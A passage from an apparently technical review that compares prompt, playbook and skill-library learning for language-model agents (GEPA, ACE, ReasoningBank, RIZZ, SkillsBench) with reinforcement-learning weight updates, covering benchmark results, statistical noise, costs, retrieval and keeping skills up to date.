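The "6%" is a difference of about 6 percentage points between the two averages. Nearly all of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA leads GRPO by 19.0 and 13.7 points. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead is only 0.7 points, and on AIME it trails by 6 points.

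The claim of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000, or about 35 times as many. IFBench is an odd place to measure efficiency, because GEPA gained only 1.7 points there and GRPO finished below its starting score. The count also leaves out the rollouts GEPA made after finding that prompt, though there was no way to tell at that point that further search would find nothing better. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, which is still a large reduction. Most of GEPA's rollouts were used to score candidate prompts, so a smaller validation set might reduce the number further.

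GEPA also received more information from each rollout. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a number. Being able to use such feedback is an advantage of text. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that GEPA's success with few rollouts may therefore reflect richer feedback rather than a general advantage of changing prompts over changing weights. The paper also cites a study in which a simpler prompt search method gave competitive results and GRPO did better on some tasks.

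The comparison may not have been fair to GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO far more rollouts than GEPA, tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, and used validation scores to decide when to stop. But 24,000 rollouts is a short run by their own account, since they cite projects that used up to hundreds of thousands. Each of the 500 training steps covered only four tasks, with 12 rollouts for each. They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those are the same as the 500 training steps, the weights changed only 25 times.

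Agrawal and colleagues' GRPO runs trained only a LoRA, with 48 rollouts per step and a learning rate of 0.00001, which controls the size of each update. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a LoRA at learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.0002 and 400 to 1,024 rollouts per step. This suggests that GRPO could have learned more with other settings, but it doesn't show that the lower rate was a mistake, because the model and tasks were different. Agrawal and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning and found a similar gap, but only on a simplified version of HoVer.

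### Later tests

The Fast-Slow Training paper, of which GEPA's lead author Lakshya Agrawal is a joint first author, is less favourable to text alone, stating that optimising the context "cannot by itself typically match the performance gains" of changing the weights. Its main experiments again used Qwen3-8B, but ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps. With GEPA alone, performance improved quickly and then levelled off.

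Combining the two methods did best. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate where its score would level off, and the table gives those estimates.

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Reinforcement learning with GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims (a hard version of HoVer) | 17.3% | 25.0% |

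These results are partly extrapolated, because the curves continue beyond the last training step, but they suggest that good prompts add something that longer training alone does not. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gave every method the same compute budget at each stage and also found that text alone was insufficient in most settings.

Other researchers have tested GEPA on newer models without running GRPO for comparison. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) promotes a rival optimiser, ReAPO, and comes from UiPath, which sells agent products. Its scores are averages of five test runs per prompt. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies why GEPA works on some tasks and not on others. Each cell below gives the score before and after GEPA.

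| Model | Tested by | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Agrawal and colleagues | 42.3 → 62.3 | 35.3 → 52.3 | 36.9 → 38.6 | 27.3 → 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dumitrescu and colleagues | 60.2 → 69.7 | 36.9 → 57.3 | – | 63.0 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Dumitrescu and colleagues | 60.2 → 69.1 | 45.4 → 58.5 | – | 78.7 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gao and colleagues | – | – | 35.0 → 39.1 | 47.0 → 46.9 |
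| Qwen3-1.7B | Gao and colleagues | – | – | 24.5 → 31.0 | 35.6 → 34.2 |

The large gains on the search tasks hold up well, but the gain on AIME does not. To search Wikipedia in steps, a model has to learn how one particular system works, which a page of instructions can explain. Competition mathematics depends more on whether the model already has the necessary skills.

Small differences on AIME mean little because the test has only 30 problems. Even after five runs, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.5-9B with its original prompt ran from 59.7 to 66.3. GRPO's 6-point lead over GEPA in the 2025 paper is about as wide as that interval. Dumitrescu and colleagues warn that a single run can give a misleading ranking of methods.

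Gao and colleagues explain the difference between tasks in terms of noise. Suppose a system tries N prompts on one question and samples M answers with each, and prompt n succeeds with probability pₙ. The expected spread in the measured scores has two parts:

E[Var] = ((N − 1) / N²) Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1 / N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The first part is luck in the sampled answers, and the second is the real difference between prompts. An optimiser can learn only from the second. On IFBench the real differences were larger than the luck, and on AIME they were smaller.

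Suppose a model solves 50% of AIME problems with one prompt and 54% with another. If it answers 30 problems once with each prompt, chance alone moves each measured score by about √(0.25 / 30) ≈ 9 points, so the worse prompt will often score higher. For the 4-point difference to equal two standard deviations, the model would need to give about 1,250 answers per prompt.

Adding more problems did not solve this, because a prompt that helped on one problem often hurt on another and the effects cancelled out. Gao and colleagues therefore selected two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the pair on which results varied most between prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train one model to write prompts for a second, frozen model. Qwen3-4B improved from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. This was the best of five selections they tried, and one of the others lowered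 the score, so choosing the problems is not yet reliable.

The winning prompt told the model to write out its raw thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt for the same model contained advice about line segments of fixed length, apparently taken from a training problem. ReAPO also raised AIME scores where GEPA did not, by 9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 4 for Qwen3.5-122B. Prompt text can therefore help with mathematics if the optimiser finds general advice about how to work.

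In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% in one optimisation run, and average response time fell by 30%. The new prompt instructed the model to give only the final answer in a box, with no explanation after it. The improvement is useful, but part of it may come from answers that were easier for the grader to read rather than from better mathematics.

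### Training-Free GRPO's comparison

Cai and colleagues compare a frozen model that reads a library, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with smaller models that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning. The frozen model has 671 billion weights, and the trained models have 32 billion each. All of them could run code while solving AIME problems, and each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

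| Model | What it learned from | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Nothing | – | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Library | $18 | 82.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Nothing | – | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (AFM) | $10,000 | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing | – | 29.1% | 19.5% |
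| Qwen3-32B | Library | $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |

The headline comparison is between the second row and the trained models. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek with a library beats ReTool by 15.7 points, but DeepSeek without one already beats it by 13.0, so most of the lead comes from starting with a much stronger model. The library adds 2.7 points, which is less than one extra problem out of 30.

Among the 32-billion-weight models, training produced a much larger gain: ReTool added 37.4 points on AIME 2024, while the library added 4.4. The comparison is also imperfect, because Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B are different models, although they started with almost the same score on AIME 2024. Training also used thousands of examples, while the library used 100. But a 33-point difference is too large to dismiss, and it contradicts the idea that a library matches reinforcement learning at a tiny fraction of the price.

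The library also did little for Qwen2.5-72B, which improved from 13.5% to 14.9% on AIME 2024. Still, at $4 for 4.4 points, the library cost about $0.90 per point, compared with about $270 per point for ReTool, so a developer who needs only a slight improvement should try text first. The figures don't show that spending another $10,000 on text would bring the remaining 33 points.

Results on web search were similarly modest. On WebWalkerQA, which asks questions that require moving through websites, a library raised DeepSeek's score from 63.2% to 67.8%. The score of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues conclude that a model must already be capable before a library can help it. That may be true, but they tested QwQ-32B on only 51 questions, so it got 13 right instead of 14. With three tries at each question, it solved 23 with the library and 22 without.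 These differences are too small to show that the library helped or harmed QwQ-32B.

### When training pays for itself

Cai and colleagues also give enough detail to compare total costs. Repeating ReTool's training took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at $0.50 an hour. Learning the library took six hours, used 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens, and cost about $18.

Afterwards the trained model is cheaper to run. Four GPUs cost $2 an hour and can solve about 400 problems in that time, or $0.005 per problem. DeepSeek with the library uses about 60,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens per problem, which costs $0.02. The total costs are equal after n problems, where

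10,000 + 0.005n = 18 + 0.02n

n = 9,982 / 0.015 ≈ 665,000

This assumes the GPUs are always busy. They still rent for $2 an hour when there is little work, so the cost per problem rises, while the library's cost depends only on how much it is used.

| Problems per hour | Trained model, per problem | Library, per problem | Training pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (GPUs fully used) | $0.005 | $0.02 | 665,000 problems (69 days) |
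| 200 | $0.010 | $0.02 | 998,000 problems (208 days) |
| 125 | $0.016 | $0.02 | 2.5 million problems (2.3 years) |
| 100 or fewer | $0.020 or more | $0.02 | Never |

A small shop whose agent handled 50 such problems an hour would therefore lose money by training and renting its own model. A company with steady heavy traffic would recover the cost of training in about ten weeks, if it kept the model that long.

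The calculation also assumes that the two systems' answers are equally good, but on AIME 2024 the library system was right 82.7% of the time and the trained model 67.0%. Per correct answer, the library system costs about $0.024 and the trained model about $0.0075, so training pays for itself after about 597,000 correct answers. The break-even point changes little because the trained model is so much cheaper to run. But this counts only the fee wasted on a wrong answer. If the shop wrongly refunds a kettle, the mistake costs far more than two cents, and the more accurate system may be cheaper at any volume.

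The $0.015 difference comes mostly from using a very large model. DeepSeek would cost roughly as much per problem without the library, and perhaps slightly more, since Cai and colleagues found that the library reduced how often the model ran code. The break-even point therefore comes from comparing a large frozen model with a small trained one. If the library and the weight update were applied to the same model, their running costs would differ only by the price of processing the library's text.

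### What a long playbook costs to read

ACE's playbooks are longer than GEPA's prompts, and the model reads the whole playbook every time. Prompt caching greatly reduces the cost, because providers charge less for opening text that they have already processed for another request. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran ACE with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's servers took 91.8% of the input tokens from the cache, and the input bill was 82.6% lower than the full price for the same tokens. These figures imply that a cached token cost a tenth of the usual price, because

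0.918 × 0.9 ≈ 0.826

Once cached, a 10,000-token playbook would then cost about as much to read as 1,000 uncached tokens. The 91.8% covers all the input, so some of the cached text may be the agent's own earlier steps rather than the playbook. The saving also depends on many requests starting with the same text. A system that retrieves different entries for every request reads fewer tokens but can reuse less cached text, and if a shop has only a few customers a day, its cached text may expire between requests.

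Writing the playbook also took relatively little time and money. On AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, ACE needed 357 rollouts and 2.6 hours, while GEPA needed 1,434 rollouts and 15 hours. One reason is that GEPA tests every promising prompt on a validation set, whereas ACE simply adds its new lessons. On FiNER, the test of labelling financial documents, ACE cost $2.90 and Dynamic Cheatsheet $17.70.

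GEPA is not expensive. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 optimising prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini on all six benchmarks. Dumitrescu and colleagues recalculated the cost from the logged tokens at October 2026 prices and got $64.50, compared with $17.40 for ReAPO.

### Learning without correct answers

Inexpensive learning is useful only if the lessons are correct, and that depends on the feedback. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1 on FiNER, where the model must choose among 139 labels, and on Formula, which requires financial calculations.

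| Method | Sees correct answers while learning | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | – | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| GEPA | Yes | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| ACE, learning before the test | Yes | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE, learning before the test | No | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE, learning during the test | Yes | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, learning during the test | No | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2% | 69.5% |
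| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3% | 62.5% |

On FiNER, ACE's gain almost disappeared without correct answers to learn from, and when it had to learn during the test, it scored lower than the model with no library. A wrong label produces no error message, so the model cannot detect the mistake from its own attempt. It may then store an incorrect rule and repeat the mistake. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored lower than the plain model on both tests.

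ACE did much better on Formula, where it gained 15.5 points when it learned before the test without correct answers. A calculation may give the model more to check, since the working can show a missing term or an impossible result. When ACE learned during the test, it scored 2 points higher without correct answers than with them, but this difference is probably noise.

Training-Free GRPO also depended on access to correct answers. DeepSeek improved by 5.4 points on AIME 2025 with them, but by only 1.0 point when it had to guess which of its attempts were right by comparing them.

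Dumitrescu and colleagues measured how much detailed feedback matters by withholding information from ReAPO. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the prompts and had access to individual failures, the score on HotpotQA was 68.5%. When it was given only the overall score, it kept the original prompt, which scored 39.3%.

GPT-5 reached 66.8% on HotpotQA with only the overall score to guide it. Dumitrescu and colleagues suspect that its prompt drew on prior knowledge of how to do well on such a familiar public benchmark. On one of UiPath's own tasks, scheduling meetings, GPT-5 raised the score from 51.4% to 71.1% when it had access to the failures, but lowered it to 36.1% when it had only the overall score. Some of the gains on public benchmarks that researchers attribute to learning from experience may therefore come from the prompt-writing model's prior knowledge, and may not carry over to a company's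 unusual task.

In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) tested ACE on Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks are harder and more varied than AppWorld's. The agent attempted each task only once and tried to apply what it learned to later tasks. ACE did not consistently improve on agents that learned nothing from earlier tasks.

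The experiment could not show why, so Hu examined 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and records of the attempts. All 74 had some problem with the benchmark itself. Hu also found good evidence of a mistake by the agent in 35 of them, but not in the other 39. Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them, so they can't be used to estimate how many Toolathlon tasks are faulty overall.

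Such tasks are a serious problem for a system that learns from failure. If a grader marks a correct refund as wrong, the model that reviews the transcript will probably still find something to blame and write an entry about it. Later tasks then start with a rule that was never needed. Weight updates have the same problem, because training on the same scores would push the weights in the wrong direction. AppWorld suits ACE better because its tasks are related and reuse the same apps, so a good lesson has many chances to help. Toolathlon's tasks are more varied, and Hu names this lack of recurring experience as another possible reason for the result.

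## Finding the right strategy and keeping the library current

A stored lesson helps only if it appears in the prompt for the tasks it applies to, and only while it is still true. A shop with ten entries in its library can show its agent all of them and have an employee reread them every month. With ten thousand entries, software has to choose which ones the agent reads, and an outdated entry can go unnoticed for a long time.

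### Three ways to deliver an entry

Software can place the whole library in every prompt, as ACE does. It can search for the entries that most resemble the current task. It can also give the model a short description of each entry and let the model choose which to open, as agents do with Agent Skills.

Putting the whole library in the prompt misses nothing but takes a lot of context. Similarity search returns a short list but, as *CaSKG* points out, treats each skill as an independent text. It might find the shop's skill for issuing refunds but miss the order-lookup skill it depends on.

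An agent with tens of thousands of skills has to search them, because even short descriptions of them all would take too many tokens to load. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gathered 34,198 skills from public code repositories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, found that a typical SKILL.md file has about 1,200 tokens. At that length, loading all 34,198 files would take about 41 million tokens, and loading only a 50-token description of each would still take 1.7 million.

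Liu and colleagues measured how much an agent's performance drops with each step away from ideal skill delivery. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks with human-written skills, and ran each task three times in every setting. The distractors were other relevant-looking skills from the large collection.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
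|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The task's own skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| The same skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | – |
| A search of the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |

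The right skills added 20 points for Claude when it had to load them, but fewer than 5 when it had to find them itself. Much of this loss occurred even when Claude didn't need to search. When the skills were already in its folder and it could choose whether to load them, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of attempts, and adding distractors reduced this to 31%. Training a lesson into the weights avoids this kind of loss because the model doesn't have to choose to load it.

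Loading a skill is not enough. Kimi opened skills much more often than Claude, but did no better when instructed to load them all. Software matters too, because the models ran in different agent programs that present skills differently.

Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the main problem, which seems to contradict these results. But they count an attempt as using skills if the agent opens at least one of those supplied with the task. An agent that needs three skills and opens only one counts as using skills, though it may lack most of the instructions it needs. Their agents also had no large collection to search.

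### When the most similar entry is the wrong one

Similarity search usually compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that ACE also uses to find duplicates. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning, but the embeddings in this invented example have only two. The first number is high for messages about damaged kettles, and the second is high for messages about getting money back. Every embedding in the example has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers.

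| Message | Embedding | Similarity to the new request |
|---|---|---|
| New request: "My kettle's lid is cracked. Can I have my money back?" | (0.80, 0.60) | – |
| Past task A: "My kettle's lid is cracked. Can you send a new one?" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Past task B: "I don't want this toaster. Can I have a refund?" | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |

Task A produced an entry about checking that a spare part is in stock, and task B produced the entry about looking up the purchase date. The new request needs the entry from task B, but the search ranks task A first because task A involves the same product and fault as the request and shares most of its words. If the software injects only one entry, the agent reads about spare parts and then promises a refund without looking up the purchase date.

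The shop could index each entry by the situation it applies to, such as "a customer asks for money back", instead of by the message that produced it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that making skills easier to retrieve was a recurring maintenance concern. It suggests automatically generating descriptions of when each skill applies.

An agent can also find more of the right skills by refining its own searches. When Liu and colleagues used the task description as a single query, the top five results included 47.0% of the skills written for the task. This rose to 63.1% when Claude could write its own queries, read the results and search again. Keyword search alone found only 26.6%, but adding it and the full text of the skills to Claude's search gave the best result, 65.5%, which still missed about a third of the skills.

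After retrieval, the agent can adapt what it found to the task. Liu and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that has no skills of its own. Searching for skills and refining them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The method worked less well when the collection held nothing relevant.

### ReasoningBank

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, used similarity search in a deliberately simple system, so that their results would depend mostly on the content of the entries. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The library starts empty, and the agent works through a stream of tasks as follows:

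1. Software computes an embedding of the new task and compares it with those of all past tasks. By default it selects the single most similar one.
2. It copies the titles and contents of that task's entries, of which there are at most three, into the system instruction. The instruction also tells the agent to discuss whether each entry is useful before acting.
3. The agent attempts the task.
4. The same model, with different instructions, reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. It has no access to the correct answer.
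5. The model writes up to three new entries. After a success, they explain what worked. After a failure, they explain what went wrong and how to avoid it.
6. Software adds the new entries to the library. It never merges or deletes old ones.

In one test task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase from an online shop. Without a library, it looked at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. With one, it followed earlier advice to open the full order history and found the right date.

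Ouyang and colleagues ran 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

| Model | Success without a library | Success with ReasoningBank | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 | 7.3 |

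Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 42.1% when the library stored records of past attempts, and 44.1% when it stored fixed workflows from successful ones. All three systems used the same retrieval method, so the written strategies probably account for the difference. Judging attempts and writing entries took additional tokens, but the agent needed fewer steps, so total token use rose by only about 4%.

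The judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, so more than a quarter of attempts produced the wrong kind of lesson. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracies and found that success rates were similar when the judge was between 70% and 90% accurate. This may be because advice such as "check the full order history" is useful whether the model thinks it explains a success or a failure.

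Retrieving more did not help. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as follows:

| Past tasks whose entries went into the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra entries bring conflicts or noise. The drop between retrieving one past task and retrieving four is only ten shopping tasks, so the steady decline is weaker evidence than it looks. It still shows that a system can't safely make up for poor retrieval by retrieving more. In the kettle example, injecting the entries from both past tasks would have supplied the rule about purchase dates, but every other request would also carry extra advice that might not apply.

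### Learning from outcomes which entries to retrieve

Similarity measures what a task is about. Whether an entry helps with it is a separate matter, which software can learn from results. *MemRL* (2026) stores three things for each memory: a representation of the request it came from, the experience itself, and a number Q that estimates how useful the experience is for similar requests. After each attempt, the system moves the Q of every memory in the prompt towards the reward r. A common rule of this type is

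Q_new = Q + α(r − Q)

where α sets how quickly the estimate changes. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so this is reinforcement learning applied to the library.

Suppose the shop ranks its entries by similarity multiplied by Q, with α = 0.3 and every Q starting at 0.5. For the customer with the cracked lid, the spare-part entry scores 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47 and the purchase-date entry 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. The software picks the spare-part entry, the agent promises a refund too early, and the reward is 0, which lowers the entry's Q to 0.35 and its score to 0.33. On the next such request, the purchase-date entry ranks first, and a success raises its Q to 0.65.

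This corrects the mistake after one failure, but it also lowers the spare-part entry's score for customers who do want a new lid. Keeping a separate Q for each kind of request would solve that, but each estimate would then be based on less evidence. Credit is also imprecise when the prompt contains several memories, since they all receive the same reward. A useless entry that often appears beside a good one will also get a high score, much as GRPO rewards a friendly greeting along with the lookup that follows it. EvoLib reduces this problem by comparing attempts with and without an entry, but this requires extra attempts.

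Developers can also train a small separate network to choose which past cases to retrieve. The network can learn more complicated patterns than a single number per memory can capture. But this moves part of the system's learning back into weights, although the lessons remain readable.

### RIZZ

If the shop's agent also answers questions from suppliers, the strategy "look up the purchase date first" won't help it tell a supplier when an invoice will be paid. *RIZZ* keeps a separate playbook, called a *branch*, for each family of tasks and chooses a branch before retrieving anything.

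A language model labels each request with a function and an application. A request for Python code might receive the label "complete-code-snippet/numpy-array". The software uses an existing branch with the same label if there is one. Otherwise it looks for a branch with the same function and a similar application. It accepts a match if the embeddings of the two application names have a cosine of at least 0.92, or if the names share enough words:

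J = words in both names / words in either name ≥ 0.40

For example, "refund-request/kettle" and "refund-request/electric-kettle" share one word out of two, so J = 0.5 and they use the same branch. They share no word with "refund-request/toaster", which would probably get its own branch. A lesson about kettles could then be kept apart from the toaster refunds where it also applies. RIZZ reduces this problem by sharing rules and successful examples between branches. It keeps records of mistakes in the branch where the mistakes occurred, because a warning is more likely to mislead outside its original setting.

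A *verifier* scores each answer, usually by comparing it with the correct one. Only attempts that score high enough can add examples to a branch, and each rule has counts of how often it has helped and harmed. The software merges redundant branches, removes old ones that rarely help, and keeps the whole prompt below 64,000 tokens.

The RIZZ researchers tested their system with Claude Haiku 4.5. TRACE and StreamBench present varied tasks in sequence, LongMemEval-S tests memory of long conversations, and τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A-Mem, a rival system, stores linked notes.

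| Benchmark | No memory | A-Mem | ACE | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench | 60.1% | 62.3% | 17.2% | 63.4% |
| TRACE | 63.7% | 63.0% | 4.7% | 70.6% |
| LongMemEval-S | 20.2% | 32.2% | 8.2% | 48.4% |
| τ-Bench | 35.2% | 30.3% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

ACE's very low scores come largely from the size of its playbook, which grew past 130,000 tokens on StreamBench and overflowed the model's 200,000-token context window on TRACE. ACE can prune its playbook at a size limit, so a different configuration might have avoided this. On τ-Bench, where the playbook stayed within the limit, RIZZ led ACE by only 3 points.

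The TRACE results are the best evidence for the branches. The largest gain, 16.4 points, was in judging the stance of Chinese texts. The router sent all 800 examples of this task to one branch without being told which task they belonged to. But RIZZ also differs from competing methods in what it stores and how it checks new material, so the totals don't show how much the routing contributed. The TRACE run cost $12.79 and took 8 hours, compared with $7.51 and 2.9 hours without memory.

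### How much advice a model can follow

Even when every entry is relevant, a model may not follow all of them. Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it follows all of them is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 for 20 instructions and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100. This assumes that adding instructions doesn't make the model worse at following each one, which is probably too optimistic.

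In SkillsBench, skills raised success by 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 points on tasks with two or three, and only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The length of the writing mattered more. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, detailed ones 14.5, and comprehensive documentation 0.7. These figures compare different tasks, and tasks that need four or more skills may be harder. ReasoningBank's test of how much to retrieve avoids that problem because it used the same tasks every time, and less text worked better there too.

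In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on 15 tasks, such as collecting a student's exam dates from email and a course website. They kept the instructions fixed and lengthened the context by adding more courses, messages and other data. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks when the relevant systems held about 8,000 tokens of data, and 34.0% at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 38.7%. Agents often forgot earlier instructions, and they stopped exploring before they had read enough.

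Part of this decline comes from the tasks, since finding every exam among more courses is harder for anyone. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result still matters for strategy libraries, because an agent may read an entry at the start of a long job and need it only after thousands of tokens of tool results, when it may no longer follow the entry.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of growing skill libraries, similarly finds that "adding skills eventually adds distractors faster than utility". The exact size limit varies between studies.

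### Skills written by people and by models

Li and colleagues tested SkillsBench's human-written skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent program. The skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Natural science gained the most, at 28.8 points, and mathematics the least, at 9.7. Li and colleagues think this is because models already know a good deal about mathematics but have seen few of the specialised procedures scientists use.

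Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In several of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where the agent's usual approach would have worked. A skill that states when it applies, and what to do if the full procedure is too slow, might avoid this.

The average gain is probably higher than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference. They also checked that skills did not contain answers, but Liu and colleagues think some come close. One task is to find which river stations flooded and on which days. Its three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting the days.

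Models did much worse when they had to write their own skills. In three combinations, the agent wrote skills for a task and then tried to solve it with them. Success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills, while human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same combinations. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed confident but wrong instructions.

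This is a poor test of learning from experience, though. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent writes the skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately, so the skill can contain only what the model already knew or could work out. *FinSkillBench* (2026) finds that self-written skills rarely helped in investment tasks either, but suggests they might if agents kept, tested and corrected them over time.

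A later paper, *Skill∞* (2026), supports that suggestion. It describes a system that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, agents succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills, 42.9% with skills they had written themselves, 56.4% with human-written ones and 60.7% with the optimised ones. A model can therefore write skills as good as a person's, but apparently not on the first attempt.

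Repeated rewriting does not help unless the model gets new information between drafts. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models revised SkillsBench's skills for 30 rounds without being told how well the skills worked. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 39.9% with the original skills to 26.7% with the final ones, and most of the drop came in the first round.

The researchers then restored the lost details that the model would not have supplied from its own knowledge, which recovered 10.4 points. Restoring the other lost details recovered 3.2. Rewriting therefore seems to remove the details that make a skill worth reading. For the shop, a model might keep "be polite and check the order", which it would have done anyway, and drop the fact that the purchase date is on the second page of the order screen.

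### When entries go out of date

A correct entry can become wrong without anyone editing it. If the shop redesigns its order screen, an instruction to read the date from the second page may send the agent to the wrong place. ReasoningBank would keep that entry for ever and retrieve it whenever a customer's message resembled the one the entry came from.

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Li (2026) changed three test websites in controlled ways after web agents had learned skills on them. The changes affected when a skill should apply, how a page looked, or whether a skill's steps still worked. Agents succeeded less often and took longer after all three kinds of change, and those that affected the steps did the most harm.

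An outdated skill can be worse than none. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared agents before and after such changes, using two models and four kinds of task. Skills that had previously helped could lower the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, or raise the cost of a task by nearly 40%, compared with using no skill. In other cases the agent noticed the change and worked around it, but the skill no longer saved much effort, which a shop that monitored only its success rate would miss.

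Soatto's remedy, *selective maintenance*, reuses checks from earlier successful runs. In the shop it might work like this:

1. When the agent handles a refund correctly, the software records a check, such as "the second page of the order screen contains a purchase date".
2. Later, the software repeats the check without calling the language model, and finds no date there.
3. It tests whether this difference conflicts with anything in the skill. A new background colour would not, but a missing date does.
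4. It changes the affected line to refer to the first page, leaves the rest of the skill alone and tests the new version. If a local repair isn't enough, it rebuilds the skill.

Nobody has to tell the system what changed. Maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and cut steps by up to 37% compared with keeping the outdated skill, though the typical benefit may be much smaller. The method also needs something that a program can check, so it suits the location of a date on a screen better than advice on calming an angry customer.

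Skills for using a particular software project can become obsolete when a new version comes out. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) found that even the strongest agents struggled to update such skills reliably when given the official changes to the code. An update can also break tasks that still worked. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) therefore pairs each task that a change disrupts with one that it leaves alone, to test whether an update restores the first without breaking the second. It also follows a skill through several changes, because a mistake in one update can persist into the next.

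Usage scores can also reveal outdated entries. With α = 0.3, three failures in a row lower an entry's Q from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.31. SkillForge's fitness measure can fall much more slowly. A fast score also drops after mere bad luck, and both kinds detect a problem only after customers have suffered from it, whereas replaying checks can find it beforehand.

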